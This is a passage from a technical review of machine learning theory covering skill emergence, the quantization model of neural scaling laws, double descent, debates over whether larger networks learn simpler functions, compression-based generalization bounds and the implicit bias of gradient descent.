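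The comparison changes again if the models get equal compute instead of equal steps, since each step takes more compute in a larger model. If compute is measured as steps times parameters, then compared with the 160-million-parameter model, the 410-million one needed about 0.8 times as much compute to acquire the skill and the billion-parameter one needed 1.9 times as much. A developer with just enough compute for the 160-million-parameter model to acquire the skill would see the billion-parameter model fail.

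The steepness of the jump depends on how strongly size affects learning speed. In the two-weight network with a starting value of 0.000001, suppose that learning speed is proportional to the number of parameters and that training time is fixed. A network that has learned 10 per cent of the component when training ends would need to be 1.4 times as large to learn 90 per cent. If speed grows with the square root of size, it would need to be 1.9 times as large, and if speed grows with the tenth root, about 25 times as large. In the last case, every network still improves abruptly during training, but the final scores rise gradually with size.

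Induction heads are the extreme case because they form at about the same point in training in models of very different sizes. Every model with at least two layers therefore has them by the end of an ordinary run. The only jump across sizes is between one layer and two, and a longer run would not remove it. Random variation in learning time can also blur a jump. If models of one size take between 5,000 and 50,000 steps to learn a skill, a 20,000-step run will succeed with some seeds and fail with others. If the whole range shifts downwards as models get larger, the average over seeds will rise gradually with size.

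### Progress measures are not yet forecasts

If a network improves steadily while its loss is on a plateau, measuring the right quantity could make the later drop in loss predictable. *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) proves that, in one simplified setting, a network can learn the relevant features while its loss stays within 1 per cent of its starting value, and the loss drops only later. Predicting that drop would require examining the network's weights, because the loss curve would show no sign of it.

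It is hard to know what to measure. Barak and colleagues chose a measure suited to sparse parity, a task whose solution they already knew. Baherwani and colleagues found the important attention patterns in a checkpoint that had already acquired the skill. These methods can explain a jump afterwards, but they don't identify which of a model's many changing quantities to track for a skill that no model has yet shown.

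Researchers have come closest to a real forecast with induction heads, because they have known since 2021 how these heads work. Dong used five Pythia models to fit a formula that predicts when the induction head will appear from when the previous-token head, which sits in a lower layer, appears. He then applied the same formula to six other models. All six predictions fell within 25 per cent of the true time, with a median error of 5 per cent. This is a better test than a close fit to past runs, though five of the six models were versions of Pythia trained on text with duplicates removed. When he used randomly chosen heads instead of the previous-token head, the error was 42.5 per cent, about what guessing would give.

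Dong presents this as a counterexample to the claim that skills emerge at random times, but the two findings are compatible. Even if it may be impossible to predict before training when a given seed will acquire a skill, an earlier event in the same network can narrow the estimate once training is under way. To extend such forecasts beyond induction heads, researchers would have to name the precursor before the skill appears and report how often the precursor occurs without the skill following. Even a reliable precursor would not guarantee that the skill lasts. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) cites experiments in which the ability to learn from the prompt emerged and then faded as training continued.

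## How many small jumps can add up to a smooth loss curve

Unlike induction heads, most skills matter for too few tokens to visibly change the average loss. A network could therefore learn thousands of them abruptly, at different times, while its average loss fell smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a model that also explains why the curve is a power law. They suppose that a network's knowledge divides into skills, which they call quanta, each of which the network either has or lacks.

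### From skill frequencies to a power law

Rank the skills from most to least used. The model assumes that a randomly chosen token depends on skill k with probability

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)

Here α is a positive constant, and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Zipf distribution, the pattern that word frequencies roughly follow. In the simplest version, each token needs only one skill, learning any skill lowers the loss on its tokens from b to a, and networks learn the most-used skills first. After n skills, the loss is still high only on tokens that need a skill ranked below n, so

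L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …) ≈ a + (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1))

The reducible loss, which is the part above a, therefore falls as n^−α. With α = 1, the exact sums are as follows.

| Skills learned | Reducible loss left | Further drop from the next skill |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 15 points |
| 10 | 5.8% | 0.5 points |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.006 points |

Even where the loss curve looks smooth, each skill is learned all at once. The first few drops in loss would be easy to see on a plot, but by the hundredth skill the drops are far too small to see.

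Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law for parameters by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A network with N parameters then has room for N/C skills, and its reducible loss falls as N^−α. For data, they assume that a network needs τ examples that use a skill to learn it. In D examples, skill k comes up about D × p_k times, so the last skill learned is skill n, for which D × p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), and the reducible loss falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

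The data exponent is smaller because later skills are rarer. With α = 1, a network needs ten times as many parameters to hold 100 skills as to hold 10, but a hundred times as much data to learn them, because the hundredth skill is a hundred times rarer than the tenth. Training steps have the same exponent as data if the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency.

Each of these laws assumes that the other resources are ample. When they aren't, this account predicts that the scarcest one sets the number of skills a model learns. In practice, developers can partly make up for a smaller model with more data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same account to motivate a formula in which parameters and data together determine the number of skills.

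Fitted exponents provide a rough check on the model. Hoffmann and colleagues published a parameter exponent α of 0.34, which implies a data exponent of 0.25 under the model, and they reported 0.28. Michaud and colleagues noted that this pair was slightly closer to their formula than to equal exponents. But the corrected data exponent is 0.366, while the model would give 0.26, which is evidence against the model. Michaud and colleagues thought exponents from other studies were too messy to settle the question.

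### A task built to fit the model

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data designed to satisfy its assumptions. In multitask sparse parity, each input has 100 random bits and a marker for one of 500 subtasks. The correct answer for each subtask is the parity of three bits specific to that subtask, and the subtasks' frequencies follow the power law with α = 0.4. The researchers trained networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

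The loss on each subtask plateaued and then dropped. Networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell approximately as a power law in parameters, data and training steps.

The exponents didn't match the theory exactly. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured one was 0.45. This is partly because rare subtasks took less extra time to learn than expected, with learning time scaling as frequency to the power −0.81 instead of −1. Using −0.81 in the model raises the prediction only to about 0.35. The finite number of subtasks may also have steepened the curve, since the loss reaches zero once a network has learned all 500.

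The experiment shows that many abrupt gains can produce a power law. It can't show that this happens in language, because the researchers built the separate skills and their frequencies into the data.

### What theory has since proved

The quantization model assumes that networks learn each skill abruptly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) derived this abruptness in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*. They gave each skill its own pair of weights, as in the two-weight network described above, and made the speed of learning proportional to the skill's frequency. Every skill then follows the same S-shaped curve, stretched in time by 1/p_k. With α = 1, the second skill takes four times as long to learn as the first, and the third nine times as long. Summing these curves gives the same exponents that Michaud and colleagues derived for parameters, data and training time.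 If a developer divides compute optimally between model size and training time, the exponent for compute is α/(α+2).

Nam and colleagues then compared their equations with a real two-layer network. They tuned one constant for each resource (training time, data and width) on a network that learned a single parity task, and used these constants to predict when a network trained on five tasks would learn each one. The predictions roughly matched the real network's results as each resource increased, but the real network took longer to finish learning each skill because several neurons contributed to it at different speeds. The results were noisiest for width, since networks sometimes used their neurons for a rare skill before a common one.

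In these equations, the skills exist from the start and can't interfere with one another. Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, removed both simplifications. Their two-layer network has to imitate a function that is a sum of many components, each depending on the input along one direction. The p-th strongest component has strength p^−β, with β > 1/2. The neurons start out pointing in random directions, and any neuron could come to align with any component.

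They proved that the network learns the p-th component abruptly, at a time roughly proportional to p^β, and that learning it removes about p^(−2β) from the squared error. With β = 1, the network has learned about t components after t units of time, so the remaining error is the sum of 1/p² over all later components, which is about 1/t. For other values of β, the error falls as t^(−(2β−1)/β).

The abruptness comes from the same kind of feedback as in sparse parity. Let x be the squared overlap between a neuron's direction and the direction it will eventually learn, where 1 is a perfect match. In one case that Ren and colleagues work through, x at first obeys dx/dt = 8ax², where a is the component's strength. The solution is

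x(t) = 1 / (1/x₀ − 8at)

With 2,048 input dimensions, a typical starting value is about 1/2,048. After 90 per cent of the wait, x is only 0.005, and after 99 per cent it is 0.05. Once a neuron matches its component, the component no longer contributes to the error or attracts other neurons. The components therefore barely interfere with one another, which Nam and colleagues had to assume.

The proof requires inputs drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, components at right angles to one another, and a type of function that produces long plateaus. It is unclear whether anything similar holds for text.

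### Looking for steps in language models

Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million individual tokens. On some tokens, the loss dropped at one model size. On most, it improved at several sizes. They call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic, by analogy with traits that depend on one gene or on many. A gradual curve can then be the sum of many small steps, which makes it consistent with the hypothesis but also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. The abrupt curves are not conclusive either, because there was only one run of each size, so a drop could be noise.

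They also tried to identify individual skills. If predicting two tokens relies on the same part of a network, training on either should change the weights in similar ways. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well, calculated how training on each would change the weights, and grouped tokens whose changes pointed in similar directions. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence.

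If these groups are skills, their sizes should follow the assumed power law. The parameter exponent measured on Pythia, 0.083, implies that size should fall as rank to the power −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, and Michaud and colleagues put its uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they applied the method to multitask sparse parity, where the true power was −1.4, it gave about −1.1.

The prediction is also uncertain. An exponent of 0.083 is close to the one Kaplan and colleagues found using a formula without irreducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues included irreducible loss in their formula and found an exponent of 0.34, which would imply −1.34. The measurement cannot distinguish between these two predictions. It also covers only tokens with a loss below 0.1 nats, while most of the average loss comes from tokens with losses of roughly 3.5 to 7 nats.

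Later researchers looked for abrupt changes during training. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) describes a model trained to fill in missing words. Its validation loss fell smoothly, but its ability to use context improved in a series of abrupt steps, first for long stretches of context and then for shorter ones.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, searched for such changes without choosing the skills in advance. They trained a 9-million-parameter transformer to add three-digit numbers and grouped the digits of its answers by the shape of their loss curves. This separated the digits by position but did not isolate the skill of carrying, since carries made up at most 51 per cent of any group. They then split each change in loss into contributions from movement along different directions in weight space. When they grouped digits by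 these contributions, carries made up 97 per cent of one group.

By their measure, 36 per cent of the new groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had levelled off, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary loss curves. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups that shared a grammatical pattern, such as "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

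The carrying result is good evidence that an average can hide a skill, but the number of breakthroughs is weaker evidence that learning is sudden. Kangaslahti and colleagues place a breakthrough where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. Contributions along different directions can also cancel out, so one can jump while the model's predictions change gradually.

The largest study of individual tokens is *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026). They did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of text. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each token's loss and called the curve's midpoint the token's learning time. Many tokens had early learning times and progressively fewer had late ones, roughly following a power law. By combining these times with a single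 average shape for the drop in a token's loss, they closely reproduced the slope of the total loss curve. The same method worked when they replaced training steps with the amount of data or the size of the model.

Frequent tokens tended to be learned early, as the quantization model predicts, and tokens in computer code were learned late. Wang and colleagues also trained a small transformer on equal numbers of arithmetic problems from ten levels of difficulty. Its loss fell in nearly a straight line instead of a power law, which supports the view that the spread of learning times shapes the total loss curve. In another test, they gave more weight to documents with many tokens that a reference model had learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. Between those steps, the validation loss fell 11 per cent faster.

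All this is strong evidence that models learn different tokens at different times, but much weaker evidence that they learn each one abruptly. An S-shaped curve can be shallow, so it can fit a slow decline as well as a sudden one. Wang and colleagues say they use it as a convenient description, not an exact law. Their fit also allows only one main transition per token, whereas Michaud and colleagues saw most tokens improve at several model sizes.

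### Skills that depend on other skills

The original model treats skills as independent. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises it. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat give skills prerequisites in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026). In their version, a network next learns the available skill with the highest ratio of usefulness to difficulty, and difficulty depends on what the network already knows. For example, computing x⁸ is easier for a network that can already square numbers.

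One experiment trained a network on parity tasks, some of which built on others. The network learned the basic tasks first when it trained on both kinds about equally often. But when it trained on the advanced tasks five times as often, it learned most of them directly, before the basic ones. A skill's frequency alone therefore doesn't determine when a network learns it.

The total loss can still fall smoothly despite these dependencies. Minniti and colleagues show that the power law still holds if skills become rarer at the right rate as they become more specialised, though this adds an assumption about the data. Dependencies could also make the total less smooth, because a network that learns a prerequisite shared by many skills may then learn those skills in quick succession.

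### Power laws without separate skills

A power law in the loss can also arise without all-or-nothing skills. Michaud and colleagues describe a rival theory by Sharma and Kaplan, in which the exponent depends on the number of dimensions along which the data vary. For example, when a smooth curve is approximated with flat segments, doubling the number of segments halves the typical error. On a surface with d dimensions, halving the error takes 2^d times as many pieces, so the error falls as the number of pieces to the power −1/d. Each extra piece makes the approximation slightly finer, and no new ability appears at any size.

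The loss can also follow a power law when the data contains none. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, trained two-layer transformers on random walks through a network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 random links. The models had to predict the next point from the current one. All the points came up about equally often, and the data contained no power law. The loss still followed a power law in both the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which fitted much better than an exponential curve.

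On this task, a model can improve by estimating the probability of each link more accurately, without learning a long list of skills that differ in frequency. This doesn't show that language works the same way, but it makes a smooth power law poor evidence for the quantization model. Zipf's law for words doesn't specifically support the quantization model either. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) connects it to the scaling of loss through vocabulary growth and the entropy of text, rather than through all-or-nothing skills.

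To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to train many networks with different random seeds at closely spaced sizes and compare their losses on the same tokens. If predicting a token depends on one all-or-nothing skill, the runs should split into a high-loss group and a low-loss group near the size at which networks begin to learn that skill. If learning is continuous, the runs should form one group whose loss shifts gradually with size. Michaud and colleagues suggest checking whether the average over seeds falls smoothly, but an average can hide such a split. The counting and addition experiments by Zhao and colleagues are closer to this test, though they used artificial tasks.

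Tokens that depend on many skills need a different test, since their losses would form a single group on either view. If a hundred tokens share a skill that the network learns at different times depending on the random seed, all hundred should improve early in some runs and late in others. Disabling the part of the network responsible for that skill should raise the loss on those tokens and few others. To find out whether that part develops all at once, researchers would also have to save the network often enough to see any intermediate stages.

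## Why a network with more parameters can act like a simpler one

In the quantization model, extra parameters give a network room for more skills. They could also give it room to memorise errors and coincidences in its training data. Large networks often fit their training data perfectly and still predict well, contrary to what classical statistics predicts. In the classical account, a model with too few parameters underfits, missing real patterns, and one with too many overfits, matching quirks of its training examples that do not recur in new ones. Test error should therefore fall as parameters are added, reach a minimum and rise again. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes a standard textbook's warning that a model with no training error will typically do badly on new data. One proposed explanation for why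 large networks still predict well is that, among the functions that fit the training data, a larger network learns a simpler one.

### Networks that memorise random labels

The classical prediction is based on capacity, the ability of a set of functions to fit arbitrary labels. If a set is too limited to fit random labels, none of its functions is likely to fit real labels by luck, so a good fit in training is evidence of good predictions on new data. Large networks might still meet this condition if training could reach only a small subset of the functions they can represent.

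Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this possibility on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They trained a network with 1.65 million parameters on the 50,000 training images, then replaced every label with a random one and trained a fresh copy with the same settings. Both copies reached 100 per cent training accuracy, and the random labels took longer to fit by only a small factor. On new images, the copy trained on true labels scored 86 per cent and the other scored 10 per cent, no better than guessing. On the ImageNet dataset, another network fitted 95 per cent of about a million random labels from 1,000 categories.

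Training can therefore find functions that fit pure noise, so limited capacity cannot explain why the same network does well on new images after training on true labels. Regularisation cannot explain most of it either. The network scored 86 per cent without any, and 89 per cent when the training images were randomly cropped and large weights were penalised. The number of parameters is also a poor predictor of accuracy on new images. A plainer network with 1.74 million parameters fitted the true labels perfectly but scored only 52 per cent on new images.

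These results are consistent with the classical theory. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* explains, the theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error for low-capacity sets of functions, but does not imply that high-capacity sets must do badly. Such a guarantee cannot hold for a network that interpolates noisy data. If 10 per cent of all labels are wrong at random, the network has no training error but at least 10 per cent test error, and more data with the same noise will not close that gap.

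### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues proposed that the classical curve is only the first part of a longer one. They classified handwritten digits using a weighted sum of random wave-shaped functions, with 10,000 training examples. As they added functions, test error fell and then rose to a sharp peak at 10,000 functions. At that size, the model had just enough weights to fit every training example, but it could not classify new digits at all. With still more functions, the error fell again, below its earlier minimum. They called this pattern double descent, and they called the smallest size at which a model can fit its training data the interpolation threshold.

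Error also peaked for a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, at about 50 neurons or 40,000 parameters. The evidence from random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, is weaker. Belkin and colleagues gave the trees more leaves up to the threshold, then added more trees. Averaging more trees usually reduces error, so the second descent may come from the switch to adding trees.

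Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, found the same pattern in modern image classifiers and translation models. For the image experiments, they deliberately mislabelled some of the training images, and without this noise the peak was small. According to OpenAI's summary of the same work, *Deep double descent*, the peak occurs because effectively only one function fits the data at the threshold, and forcing it to fit even a few wrong labels spoils its predictions everywhere. Larger networks can fit the same labels in many ways, and training tends to find one that predicts well.

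The effect does not require a neural network. ICLR Blogposts' *Double Descent Demystified* shows it in ordinary linear regression on data about housing, diabetes and life expectancy. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, worked out the exact error for a linear model with p features and n training examples, where the features are independent and follow a bell curve. Beyond the threshold, they choose the fit with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights, which is also where gradient descent ends if it starts from zero. When the labels contain noise with a variance of 1, fitting that noise adds this much to the squared test error:

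p / (n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2

n / (p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2

This is the variance term. The bias term is the part of the signal (the sum of the squared true weights) that the model would miss even without noise. For the features in the model, the bias is zero below the threshold and a fraction 1 − n/p of their signal above it. Features outside the model act as extra noise. The table uses 100 examples, and its last column assumes 1,000 equally useful features with a total signal of 10.

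| Features in the model | Variance from unit noise | Share of included signal missed | Total test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 21 |
| 90 | 10.0 | 0 | 111 |
| 110 | 11.1 | 9% | 120 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 90% | 10.1 |

A case with one training example shows why the variance falls while the bias grows. Suppose its label is wrong by 1 and each of p features is +1 or −1 at random. The smallest-norm fit matches this error by giving every feature a weight of size 1/p. On a new example, these weights add up with random signs, so the squared error they cause averages p × (1/p)², or 1/p. Adding features therefore reduces the effect of the wrong label, but it also shrinks the weights on features that matter. If only one feature matters and its true weight is 1, the fit gives it a weight of just 1/p.

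In the table, this dilution leaves the largest model with an error of 10.1, compared with 11 for always predicting zero. It is the best of the four models but has learned very little. A second descent therefore does not prove that a model has found the underlying pattern. Belkin, Hsu and Xu also give an example in which the modeller knows which features are most useful and adds those first. The best model then has no more features than training examples.

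Hastie and colleagues proved that the peak in test error disappears with the right amount of ridge regularisation, which penalises squared weights and so lets the model leave some noise unfitted. A developer who regularises well can increase the number of parameters past the threshold without any abrupt change in test error. Even without regularisation, the steep improvement just past the peak mostly reverses the rise in error near the threshold, rather than adding an ability that smaller models never had.

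### The argument that larger models are simpler

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger drew a broader conclusion from double descent. Writing as evhub (2019), in *Inductive biases stick around*, he argued that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Past the threshold every model fits the training data perfectly, so any further improvement must come from which fit the training method prefers. If it roughly prefers simplicity, the larger models must be finding simpler fits. Belkin and colleagues had already given a reason why this could happen, which has three steps:

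1. Among the functions that fit the data, training picks the simplest.
2. A larger network can represent every function that a smaller one can, for instance by setting the extra weights to zero.
3. The function that training picks in the larger network is therefore at least as simple as the one it picks in the smaller network.

Suppose a small network can represent three functions that fit the data, with complexities of 50, 70 and 90, and a larger network can represent those and two more, with complexities of 30 and 200. If training picks the simplest fit, the complexity of the result falls from 50 to 30. If it picks at random, the average complexity rises from 70 to 88. Whether the larger network acts like a simpler one therefore depends heavily on how training selects among the functions that fit.

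Belkin and colleagues showed the effect by fitting curves to ten points with random piecewise-linear functions. Increasing the number of functions from 40 to 4,000 reduced the scaled norm of the weights from about 695 to about 159 and made the curve look much smoother.

The argument allows both gradual and sudden gains. If each increase in size permits a slightly smoother approximation, as with these curves, the improvement is gradual. If the network first becomes able to represent a much simpler rule at a particular size, the selected function could change abruptly at that size. Once the network can represent the simplest function that fits the data, making it larger doesn't change which function is selected.

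Hubinger was replying to the idea that a training method's preferences stop mattering at large scale, because enough data overwhelms any prior belief. He cared about this because a network that searches internally for ways to reach a goal might be a simple solution, and so a likely result of training. In the comments, Rohin Shah pointed out that more data with a fixed model size weakens the influence of these preferences, while more parameters with a fixed amount of data strengthens it. Developers of language models usually increase both, so neither effect alone determines how much the preferences matter.

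### Simple by which measure?

Another commenter, John Maxwell, objected that "simple" can mean either smooth or having a short description. A tall square wave, for example, has a short description but is not smooth. Penalising squared weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, while rounding the weights shortens the description without making the function smoother. So evidence that larger models are smoother is not evidence that they contain compact procedures such as search.

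Description length is also a problematic measure, because a function that is short in one language can be long in another. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* adds that counting parameters does not avoid the problem. The curves sin(αx) have a single parameter, yet one can choose α to match any pattern of positive and negative labels on a suitable set of points of any size.

Hubinger accepts that larger models probably do not have lower Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces the model), because trained weights contain a lot of noise. He suspects that larger models have lower "essential complexity", but gives no way to measure it.

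It is also uncertain whether training minimises any of these quantities outside linear regression. Belkin and colleagues call the preference for small norms in neural networks a conjecture. Hubinger argues that if two models fit equally well and one generalises better, Occam's razor implies that it is simpler. This is circular as an explanation, because it assumes that simpler functions generalise better. Shah has the opposite intuition, that larger models are more complex, and concludes that something other than simplicity must explain double descent. To settle the dispute, researchers need a measure of simplicity that does not depend on test error.

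### Models that do not fit their data exactly

Hubinger restricts his claim to models with zero training error. Shah doubts that it will apply to powerful AI systems, which he expects to have far too few parameters to fit all their data. Chinchilla already has far too few to fit all of its data. Belkin and colleagues similarly say that matching every output in ImageNet exactly might take about a billion parameters, more than many networks trained on it have.

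When the fit is imperfect, the three-step argument no longer gives the same conclusion. Suppose training minimises the sum of misfit and complexity. A small network's best function has a misfit of 50 and a complexity of 30, for a total of 80. A larger network can also represent a function with a misfit of 20 and a complexity of 45. Training picks this more complex function because its total is only 65. A larger set of functions guarantees only that the lowest total will not rise.

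The commenter samsamoa objected, more practically, that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary, and that with early stopping, performance improves steadily with size. Samsamoa thinks a wider choice of functions and better selection among them both contribute smoothly at every size, with no switch from one to the other. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would probably remove the peak, but maintained that larger models are still biased toward better functions. If samsamoa is right, double descent is a poor explanation for sudden gains in systems trained in the usual way, even if larger networks do favour simpler functions.

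### Flexibility with a preference for simplicity

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) argues that long-established theory can explain these results. Its central idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. The main example is a polynomial with many powers of x, trained with a penalty of γ^j × w_j² on the weight w_j of x^j, where γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a weight of 1 adds 2 to the penalty if it is on x and 32,768 if it is on x^15. If the data lie on a straight line, the model learns a straight line, but it can use the higher powers when the data require them.

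Wilson compared a 15th-order polynomial that had this penalty with an unpenalised one and a 2nd-order polynomial. On three problems of different complexity, the penalised model matched or outperformed the others at every amount of training data. A 150th-order version could also fit pure noise perfectly, like the networks in the random-label experiment. So a model that can memorise noise can still generalise well from structured data. But Wilson built the preference for simplicity into the polynomial, so the example cannot show that neural networks have one.

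For networks, he relies on bounds based on compression. Choose a code for describing functions before looking at the data. If a trained network has a description of C bits in that code, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where n is the number of training examples. The number of functions that the network could have learned does not appear. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and δ = 0.05, a description of 1,000 bits guarantees a gap of at most 8 percentage points, and one of 10,000 bits a gap of at most 26. Storing 1.65 million parameters at 32 bits each gives a useless limit of about 1,900 points, so the network has to be compressible for the bound to help.

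This approach can distinguish true labels from random ones. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels from ten categories must contain about 166,000 bits of information. The formula then gives a limit of 107 percentage points, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds 100. For true labels, Wilson cites a result by Lotfi and colleagues showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the CIFAR-10 test error of a network with millions of parameters is at most 16.6 per cent.

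Wilson also argues that larger networks are often more compressible after training. He cites Maddox and colleagues, who measured effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in weight space in which a small change noticeably raises the loss. As they widened an image classifier, this number rose up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, along with the test loss. Other researchers found that larger language models tend to generate sequences with lower Kolmogorov complexity. These measurements are better evidence than good test scores alone because they do not use test error. However, Wilson notes that flatness depends on how one writes down the network's parameters, and he calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward simple solutions. He suggests that simple solutions may fill a larger share of weight space in larger networks.

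*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* objects that compression bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the data. This objection weakens compression bounds more as an explanation than as a guarantee. Once a code is fixed and a short description of a trained network is found, the bound holds whether or not the world is simple. But the bound does not explain why such a description exists or why training finds it.

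### Compression bounds for language models

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, extended these bounds to language models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Tokens in a text are not independent, so the bound concerns the prediction of each token given the text before it. It applies to a slightly altered model, with weights rounded to a few bits each and a little uniform guessing mixed into the predictions, which prevents an unlimited loss on any one token. The main quantity is the size of the compressed model, in nats per training token:

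C ≈ (N/D) × b × ln 2

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. With N/D = 1/20 and b = 3, C is about 0.1. In a typical case with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the limit on the gap between training and test loss has four parts:

| Source | Contribution (nats) |
|---|---|
| C times the loss of random guessing | 1.2 |
| Mixing in uniform guesses | 0.47 |
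| Rounding the weights | 0.1 |
| Variation in loss between tokens | 0.03 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. If the training loss is 2, the test loss is at most about 3.8, compared with 11 for random guessing. This guarantee is loose, because the gap between training and test loss is usually tiny when a model sees its text only once.

Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on Pythia models with each parameter rounded to 4 bits, leaving out the 12-billion-parameter model because rounding damaged it too badly. Their measure of variation between tokens fell with the number of parameters N as 0.27 + 8,337 / N^0.54, which gives 0.67 at 100 million parameters and 0.30 at 10 billion. Among the remaining models, rounding also did less damage to the larger ones. But the two largest parts of the bound depend only on the number of bits, the vocabulary and the ratio of parameters to tokens, so with this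 method the guaranteed gap narrows with size only through its smaller parts.

A different estimate of the compressed size gives a stronger trend. A short program and a random seed can describe an untrained network, so almost all the information in a trained one must come from the data. Finzi and colleagues estimated an upper limit on this information by adding up how much the loss on each token during training exceeded the finished model's loss. For example, if the losses on four successive tokens are 10, 5, 3 and 2 nats and the finished network averages 2, the total is 8 + 3 + 1 + 0, or 12 nats.

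Across the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 100 times the parameters, trained on 100 times the text, would contain about ten times as much information, or a tenth as much per parameter and per training token. By this measure, a larger language model is more complex in total but simpler relative to its size and the amount of its training text.

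Bounds based on this estimate tighten predictably with scale, and so do their largest parts. They were looser than the parameter-counting bounds for every model tested, but the trends suggest the information estimate will drop below the parameter count at roughly 20 to 30 billion parameters.

Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they do not explain why the models contain so little information. Their estimate comes from the shape of the training curve, so it would change if the curve fell differently. The bounds apply to the average over all tokens, so they do not limit how suddenly a single skill can appear.

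## What gradient descent and early stopping contribute

The argument that larger networks act like simpler ones assumes that training finds a simple function among those that fit the training data. For linear models, gradient descent provably does this without any penalty on complexity, and stopping early has a similar effect.

### Why gradient descent from zero finds the smallest fit

Linear regression predicts y as a weighted sum of the inputs. With squared error, each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of each training input to the weights, and that multiple is proportional to the error on that example. If the weights start at zero, they remain a weighted sum of the training inputs.

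Suppose gradient descent reaches an exact fit w, and u is any other exact fit. Both give the same predictions on the training examples, so their difference v = u − w gives zero on every training input and is therefore at right angles to all of them. Since w is a sum of training inputs, v is also at right angles to w. By Pythagoras' theorem, |u|² = |w|² + |v|², so w has the smallest norm of all exact fits. In the earlier example with x = (1, 1) and y = 2, the fits (1, 1), (2, 0) and (101, −99) have squared norms of 2, 4 and 20,002.

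Gradient descent on linear regression ends at the exact fit closest to where it began, as Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*. From (3, −3) it would end at (4, −2), which predicts 4 for the new input (1, 0) instead of 1.

The smallest fit also depends on the units of the inputs, so it is simple only relative to a particular way of writing down the data. If someone records the second input in units ten times smaller, the training example becomes (1, 10), the smallest fit is about (0.02, 0.2), and the prediction for (1, 0) falls from 1 to 0.02.

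### Maximum margin in classification

A classifier usually minimises the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the model's score for an example, taken as positive if the classification is right and negative if it is wrong. If a linear model can classify every training example correctly, scaling up weights that do so always lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues.

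Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the direction of the weights nevertheless settles down. After t steps,

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the smallest set of weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The direction of ŵ defines the maximum-margin boundary, which keeps the nearest training examples as far away as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes this result as the counterpart of the minimum-norm result for regression.

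The examples nearest the decision boundary determine the direction of the weights because each example's contribution to the gradient scales roughly as e^(−m), where m is the example's score. If two examples have scores of 5 and 10, the first contributes about 150 times as much. Once the weights have doubled, the scores are 10 and 20, and the first contributes about 22,000 times as much.

Gradient descent converges very slowly to the maximum-margin direction. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from that direction falls only as 1/ln t. To halve that distance, a run of 1,000 steps would have to continue to a million, by which time the loss would have fallen a thousandfold. However, Vardi cites a proof by Shamir that a classifier can generalise well much earlier.

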